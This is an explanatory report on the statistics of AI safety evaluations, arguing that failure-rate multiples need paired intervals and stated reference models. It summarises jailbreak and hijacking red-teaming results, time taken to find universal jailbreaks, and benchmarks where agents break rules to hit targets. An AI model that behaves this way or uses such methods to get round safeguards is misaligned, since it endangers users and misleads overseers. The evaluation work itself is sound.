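| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 19% | 38% | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 26% | 28% | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31% | 51% | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 36% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Kimi K2 fell from fourth safest of the 14 models to ninth. Llama 3.3 failed twice as often as Kimi K2 on the old prompts but slightly less often on the new ones.

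Training on the old prompts could explain only part of this. Meta released Llama 3 8B shortly before the 2024 prompts came out, and its failure rate still rose from 30% to 39%. The new prompts are also more natural in style, and half of them open with an appeal to authority, so they may test a different weakness.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports a comparison whose direction depended on the choice of prompts. After further training on mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers less often than the original model on one prompt set and more often on another.

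In Li and colleagues' results, Grok 4.20 does worse than GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks, but by very different multiples. In one, Grok 4.20 fully carried out 74% of harmful tasks and GPT-5.4 4%, a multiple of 18.5. In the other, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target, the rates were 67% and 24%, a multiple of 2.8. The 95% confidence intervals for the multiples are about 4.7 to 73 and 1.8 to 4.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The two benchmarks measure different kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5.4 was also the judge in the first.

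Benchmarks usually differ in their judges as well as their prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two by running 13 open models on five prompt sets and scoring the responses with each of five benchmarks' methods. Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's failure rate more than changing the prompts (median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points). This pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive because their sample was small.

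They also ranked the models under every combination, leaving out one scoring method that flagged nearly everything. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. A model adapted for finance ranged across nine places. The benchmarks' rankings agreed more on some subjects than others, with an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, where it is less clear what counts as harm.

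The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reports that a model can score 90% on a test of social bias with multiple-choice answers and 99% on the same questions without them. The failure rates are 10% and 1%, a multiple of 10 for the same model. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the model's behaviour may account for only part of the gap.

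### Which model goes in the denominator

After choosing the prompts, the tester still has to choose a reference model. On AIR-BENCH Live, Mistral Large had a failure rate of 83% across all four languages, the highest of the 14 models.

| Reference | Failure rate | Multiple for Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | undefined |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 7.5 |
| Average of the other 13 models | 33% | 2.5 |
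| GPT-4o | 43% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52% | 1.6 |

Each multiple is correct, but each measures how far Mistral Large is behind a different reference, such as the best model, the field as a whole or an older product. Enkrypt AI used whichever reference gave the largest multiple on each test, so its list mixed several of these comparisons.

An older reference model can also make a mediocre result sound good. Grok 4.3, with a failure rate of 28%, fails 35% less often than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but 2.5 times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5.

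The zero for GPT-5.5 has another cause. OpenAI's moderation system blocked every prompt before the model could respond, and Anthropic's did the same for Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing another model with either of these would mean comparing one that had to refuse by itself with one protected by an outside filter. That may be useful to a buyer who will use the filtered service, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 would behave without the filter.

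A group average hides differences between the models in the group, so a multiple against "frontier models" depends on which models the tester included. If the reference group were Anthropic's two models, its average failure rate would be 5.5% and Mistral Large's multiple would be 15. Removing Claude Opus 4.8 from the group would halve the multiple to 7.5.

Testers can limit their freedom in choosing a comparison model by stating a rule for the choice. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, then compared DeepSeek V4's costs with those of the one model that remained. Safety testers could use a similar rule to pick models that a buyer would realistically consider as alternatives.

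### What a fixed prompt set secures

Defenders of multiples can answer most of these objections by fixing the test in advance. AILuminate, for instance, has a fixed set of hidden prompts, with equal numbers in each hazard category, and a fixed rule for choosing the reference system. Nobody can change the mix of prompts after seeing the results or choose a more flattering reference system, so two laboratories that test the same models on it should get the same multiple, apart from chance.

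CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks for its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 before it saw the results. V4 was competitive with leading American models on benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report but did worse on some that the report had left out. Those benchmarks measured capability, but a developer could select safety tests in the same way.

A fixed test can still give hazards the wrong weights. Even with equal numbers of prompts per category, the result depends on how the designers drew the categories. AIR-BENCH Live uses the same number of prompts for each of 335 narrow risks, so a broad hazard counts for more if the designers divided it into more parts.

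Ghosh and colleagues publish grades for each hazard category partly because different uses of AI may involve different hazards. Suppose a financial adviser and a dating company both compare Grok 4.3 with Claude Haiku 4.5. If 90% of the harmful requests to the adviser's chatbot seek regulated advice and 10% seek adult content, AIR-BENCH Live's category rates give a multiple of 1.3. If the dating company receives the opposite mix, its multiple is 3.8. Neither company would get an accurate comparison from the overall multiple of 2.5.

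According to Chouldechova and colleagues, failure rates for two kinds of harm are clearly worth comparing when the prompts represent harmful requests that people actually make. Otherwise, one category may contain harder prompts. But if the prompts are weighted by real use, requests for help with biological weapons are presumably so rare that they would hardly affect the multiple, even though they could do the most damage.

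Combining several tests into one score also requires choosing how to weight them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with one of Artificial Analysis' own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model is less harmful.

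Gringras estimated how reliably a combined score would distinguish six models tested for bias, flattery, truthfulness and excessive refusal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.88. This interval is too wide to tell whether such a score is useless or very good, so the score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. None of the four tests involved jailbreaks, so the reliability of a combined score for attacks might be higher or lower.

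Keeping a test fixed also conflicts with keeping it useful. CAISI argues that security tests must change as attackers do, but any new prompts can change the multiple, as they did for Kimi K2. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing fresh prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter, which would at least show readers when the test had changed. Gray Swan keeps its prompts private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means outsiders can't inspect them, as Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the 160 public ones, to find out how many a safe model should have answered.

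## What evaluators are advised to report instead

Researchers who write about the statistics of AI evaluation mostly agree that testers should report how many prompts each model received, how many it failed on, both failure rates with confidence intervals, and the difference between the rates. Few testers do this. Arawjo cites a survey that found only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

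Researchers disagree about how to calculate uncertainty intervals for attack success rates and whether to fit a statistical model to the results. The rates don't measure how hard an attacker has to work or how useful a harmful response would be, so some institutes measure these separately.

### The paired difference

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the advice that later researchers build on or argue with. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection, so even a score on a fixed test is only an estimate. The paper recommends printing the number of questions next to each score and the standard error in parentheses below it.

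When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and analysing those differences. In a safety test, let a failure count as 1 and anything else as 0. If the two models' scores on a prompt are *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>, the variance of the measured difference over *n* prompts is

(Var(*s*<sub>A</sub>) + Var(*s*<sub>B</sub>) − 2 Cov(*s*<sub>A</sub>, *s*<sub>B</sub>)) / *n*.

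The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. An unpaired analysis leaves it out, so it overstates the uncertainty. The table shows a hypothetical result for 100 shared prompts.

| | Model B failed | Model B resisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A failed | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Model A resisted | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The models had the same result on 80 prompts, which therefore add nothing to the difference. The other 20 are called discordant. If *b* prompts broke only model A and *c* broke only model B, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 10 percentage points, and its standard error is

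√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(20 − 1) / 100 = 4.4 points.

The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points. An unpaired analysis of the same responses gives −3 to 23 points, so it would not show which model is safer.

Pairing also makes the multiple more precise. The variance of its logarithm becomes (*b* + *c*) divided by the product of the two models' failure counts, here 20/(40 × 30). The interval for the multiple of 1.33 narrows from 0.9–2.0 to 1.04–1.7. This is a reason to publish results for each prompt, whichever statistic the tester prefers.

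Pairing can't make up for too few failures, though. Suppose model A fails on 11 of 100 prompts and model B fails on one of those 11. Pairing lowers the standard error of the difference only from 3.3 percentage points to 3.0, and the confidence interval for the ratio of 11 still runs from 1.7 to 71.

Miller also gives a formula for test size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 7.85 × *V*/*δ*² prompts, where *V* is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. If model A's true rate is 11%, model B's is 1%, and B fails only on prompts that also break A, *V* is 0.09 and the tester needs about 70 prompts. Estimating the ratio of 11 to within a factor of two takes about 900. Showing that A is less safe therefore takes far fewer prompts than estimating how many times less safe it is.

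Miller suggests running each prompt several times and averaging the results, and advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers more repeatable, which Cisco did when it tested DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. In the simplest case, a choice between two one-word answers, temperature 0 makes the model always give the more likely one, so a model that would otherwise comply 5% of the time would appear never to comply.

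### Where the basic advice conflicts

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, an approach that Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo reject for small tests. For a paired difference, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each discordant count and two to the number of prompts. With 10 discordant prompts against none, this interval runs from 3.4 to 16.2 points, close to the 4.1 to 15.9 given by Miller's method. The choice of method matters more for a single rate when a model never fails, because Miller's standard error is then zero.

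Evaluators also disagree about when to say that two models differ. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way of scoring repeated attempts, advises testers to declare a difference only when the models' intervals don't overlap. In the example with 40 and 30 failures, the Wilson intervals overlap slightly, at 31% to 50% and 22% to 40%. A tester following this rule would therefore report no difference, although the paired interval excludes zero. The rule makes false claims of a difference less likely, but it can miss real differences that the data are sufficient to show. Arawjo objects that the question is about the difference between the models, which overlapping error bars don't answer.

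Arawjo also asks testers to widen their intervals when they make many comparisons. Enkrypt AI compared DeepSeek-R1 with three models on five tests, which makes 15 comparisons. If all the models were equally safe and the comparisons were independent, a tester using 95% intervals would find at least one difference 54% of the time. Correcting for this matters most when a company publishes only its largest multiples. The Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for intervals, would replace the 95% intervals with 99.7% intervals, which are about one and a half times as wide.

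### What a statistical model adds

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al.), published by NIST in February 2026, gives guidance on a more ambitious approach. It begins by distinguishing two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions like them.

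A multiple needs an interval when it is meant to apply beyond the prompts tested. "Model A failed on 11 times as many of these 100 prompts" needs none, because it only describes a completed test. But "Model A is 11 times more likely to fail" is a claim about other prompts, and the data are compatible with any multiple from about 1.4 to 84.

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In its simplest form, adapted to safety tests, the log-odds that model *i* fails on prompt *j* are

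log(*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>)) = *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *δ*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's vulnerability and *δ*<sub>*j*</sub> is how rarely the prompt works. The GLMM treats the prompt values as random draws from a bell curve and estimates them from the results of all the models together. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave similar accuracies to simple averaging but narrower intervals.

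The estimates for individual prompts may be as useful as the intervals. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, suggests using these estimates to find faulty questions. If nearly every model answers a "harmful" prompt in a safety test, the prompt may be one that a safe model should answer. The GLMM also separates variation between prompts from variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, which helps testers predict the effect of repeated attempts.

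Item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams, uses the same equation in its simplest version. CAISI uses the theory to estimate capability from data on 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and can place models on one scale even if they were given different tests. A model is more likely to solve a task when its capability *θ* is higher or the task's difficulty *δ* is lower.

Under the equation, the gap between two models, in log-odds, is the same on every prompt. In safety results, the gap often varies. On AIR-BENCH Live, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 had failure rates of 2% and 24% for weapons (an odds ratio of 15), but both had a rate of 10% for violent acts (an odds ratio of 1). A single vulnerability score for each model would hide this variation. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI used item response theory only for capability and reported safety results as rates.

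*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's version, a hierarchical Bayesian model. It groups questions into subjects and subjects into broader domains, and uses results from one group to help estimate the others. A hazard category with 20 prompts and no failures would get an estimated failure rate between zero and the tested model's average. That is sensible if the categories are similar, but it could understate a real weakness in one of them.

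Luettgau and colleagues say their method works with fewer than 20 data points, and they criticise Miller's method for needing more. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points. Both positions are reasonable, because a hierarchical model can use information from other groups of results, which a tester with only one small prompt set doesn't have.

The more serious dispute is over the prior, the assumption about likely rates that a Bayesian analysis starts from. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior so that the results alone determine the intervals. Luettgau and colleagues think a uniform prior is often unreasonable and prefer mildly informative ones. Their worked examples are about capability and start with a bell curve for overall performance that puts 95% of the probability between 12% and 88%. The table shows what happens if a safety tester applies each prior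 separately to a model that failed on 11 of 100 prompts and a model that failed on 1 of 100.

| Prior | Model A's estimated rate | Model B's estimated rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed rates) | 11% | 1% | 11 |
| Uniform | 11.8% | 2.0% | 6 |
| Bell curve from the capability examples | about 13% | about 4% | about 3 |

The table shows how much the multiple depends on the prior when there is so little data. The bell-curve prior is admittedly a poor choice for a model that rarely fails, and Luettgau and colleagues tell evaluators to check that a prior makes sense before using it.

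I would also avoid the rule that two models are equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model that passed all five of its prompts would have an interval of about 0% to 39%. That contains model A's interval, so the two would count as equivalent, although five prompts are too few to show that.

### Turning log-odds back into rates

These statistical models estimate gaps in log-odds, which convert directly into odds ratios. Some papers report the odds ratios, including *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which fits a GLMM with an effect for each prompt. But an odds ratio alone doesn't show how often an AI model fails. Model A's 11% and model B's 1% give an odds ratio of 12.2, which the table applies to easier and harder prompts.

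| Model B's rate on a prompt | Model A's rate | Multiple | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 12.2 | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points |
| 20% | 75% | 3.8 | 55 points |
| 50% | 92% | 1.8 | 42 points |

The odds ratio can also change when results are averaged over prompts. If half the prompts are like those in the second row and half like those in the last, the overall failure rates are 51.7% and 25.5%. The odds ratio of these rates is only 3.1, even though it is 12.2 on every prompt. Model A fails about twice as often overall, which readers can't calculate from the 12.2 alone. Evaluators should therefore use the fitted model to calculate a failure rate for each prompt, average those rates, and publish the averages. NIST and Luettgau and colleagues both present their main results as rates.

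UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols with the help of AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with non-experts who had only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Reporting the interval is good practice, but readers also need the success rates, because the same odds ratio could mean that 5% of the internet group and about 20% of the AI group succeeded, or 50% and 82%.

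### Measuring the attacker's effort

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it has tested. Recording only whether a jailbreak exists would therefore make all the systems look the same. The institute also measures how long an expert takes to find one. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

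CAISI measures effort by the number of attacks tried. In one of its hijacking tests, an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, and CAISI plotted the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number tried. It ran each search five times and showed the median and the middle half of the results. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. Readers can use such a curve to find the success rate at the number of attempts they expect from an attacker.

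UK AISI also states its result as a multiple, "~40x more expert effort", but some objections to multiples of attack success rates don't apply to it. Time has no ceiling of 100%, so a weak reference model doesn't limit the result. The institute gives both times, so readers can see that the harder jailbreak still took only about one working day. The ratio also has a practical meaning, because experts paid by the hour would cost about 40 times as much.

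This ratio is still sensitive to a small denominator. If the expert had needed 20 minutes for the first model instead of 10, the ratio would have halved. If each time came from a single search with a constant chance of success per minute, the 95% interval for the ratio of average times would run from about 1.1 to 1,600 (the observed ratio divided by 39 and multiplied by 39).

The expert used a publicly known vulnerability against the first model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second, so part of the 40-fold gap may reflect whether someone else had already found a weakness. Once an attacker publishes a new jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes and use it until the developer blocks it. The seven hours measure how long it took to find an attack, which may be much longer than it takes to use one.

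### Measuring how bad a failure is

An attack success rate counts a vague answer and a complete set of instructions as one failure each. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Alexandra Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead gives a refusal 0 and any other response a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. *Don't Pass@k* shows how to calculate intervals for graded scores like these.

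Suppose model A's 11 failures are one full answer and ten partial ones, and model B's single failure is a full answer. If a partial answer counts as much as a full one, model A's total is 11 times model B's. If it counts half as much, the multiple is 6, and if it counts a tenth as much, the multiple is 2. The right weight depends on how much a partial answer would help an attacker, which no statistic can show. Testers can avoid choosing a weight by publishing the number of responses at each grade.

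CAISI measures severity by the share of relevant keywords that a response contains, using a separate list for each request. On malicious hacking requests, the most effective public jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A tester who counted only compliance could have overestimated what an attacker gains from the jailbreak. But keywords don't establish that an answer is correct, and CAISI says that its biology test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy.

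### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 combines most of these measures, including rates with standard errors, curves for repeated attacks, and scores for detail. Its main findings contain no safety multiples, although CAISI's announcement about DeepSeek ten months earlier featured one.

GLM-5.2's attack success rate was zero against public hijacking attacks, so other models' rates can't be expressed as multiples of it. CAISI wrote instead that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. The tailored attacks justified this caution, because they showed that a rate of zero against public attacks didn't mean GLM-5.2 resisted better than the closed American models.

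The hacking results would also be hard to reduce to one number. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without an openly malicious purpose.

The assessment's standard errors have the same weakness as Miller's, because they fall to zero when a model never fails. GPT-5.5 scored "100.0 ± 0.0" on a set of 30 mathematics problems. That is a fair description of its performance on those problems, but the Wilson interval for its success rate on similar problems would extend down to about 89%.

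CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra safeguards on, and the Chinese models without added safeguards, as someone running them independently would. It discloses this difference and warns that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the measured rates are a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

### What developers report

Developers' safety reports are less consistent. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every response other than a refusal counts as a failure, the failure rates are 8.5% and 41%, a difference of 32.5 percentage points and a ratio of 4.8. The ratio's uncertainty interval would be about 3 to 8 with 200 independent requests and 4.1 to 5.6 with 2,000.

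OpenAI also retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and runs new automated attacks. The retests show whether old vulnerabilities have returned, but they may make the new model look safer than it is, because its developers knew about those attacks. The automated attacks are better evidence of how the model would withstand someone looking for new jailbreaks.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests together with how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would look ideal. In the summary of its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the difference between models in words, writing that the new model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". This wording doesn't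 exaggerate the gap, but readers need the rates to know how large it is.

Results from different system cards can't safely be combined, even when each card is careful. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's July card, the rates were 0.56% for Opus 5 and 7.03% for the same Opus 4.8, although both tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

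The June model looks safer than Opus 5 because its attack success rate was lower (0.41% against 0.56%). But Opus 5 looks safer when each model is compared with Opus 4.8, because its rate was 12.6 times lower than Opus 4.8's and the June model's was only 5.1 times lower. Opus 4.8's own rate more than tripled between the cards, so the attacks or settings probably changed. If that change scaled every model's rate equally, the multiples would be the better guide, but these four numbers don't show that it did. Only a test of both models under the same conditions could show which is safer.

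### Rewriting "11 times more likely"

A tester who found 11 failures against 1 could follow most of this advice in a short paragraph. The details here are invented.

> We sent both models the same 100 harmful requests, once each, without a jailbreak. Model A gave a harmful response to 11 (11%, 95% interval 6% to 19%) and model B to 1 (1%, 0.2% to 5%). Ten requests got a harmful response only from model A, and none only from model B, so the difference is 10 percentage points (3 to 16). People read all 200 responses. Of model A's harmful responses, one was a full answer and ten were partial. Model B's was a full answer. When we allowed ten tries per request, the counts rose to 30 for model A and 4 for model B.

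A headline could say that model A failed on 11 of 100 harmful requests and model B failed on 1. This is only a few words longer than "11 times more likely", and it shows readers how few failures the comparison is based on.

This report shouldn't give a ratio of the failure rates, because model B failed only once in the main test. If the tester had sent 1,000 requests and found 110 failures by model A and 10 by model B, the tester could reasonably add that model A failed "about 11 times as often (95% interval 6 to 21)". About nine failures by the safer model would be enough to justify a ratio, provided the requests are independent.

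Evaluators must also make sure the failures are real, either by having people confirm every response the judge flags or by showing that the judge's false-positive rate is far below the safer model's failure rate. They should test both models with the same requests, judge and number of tries, and with attacks that don't favor either one. They should choose the reference model before seeing the results, and report the ratio, the reference model and both success rates in the same sentence.

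In the invented report, the ratio of attack success rates falls from 11 with one attempt to 7.5 with ten, so an evaluator who reports the ratio for one of these numbers of attempts should also report it for the other.
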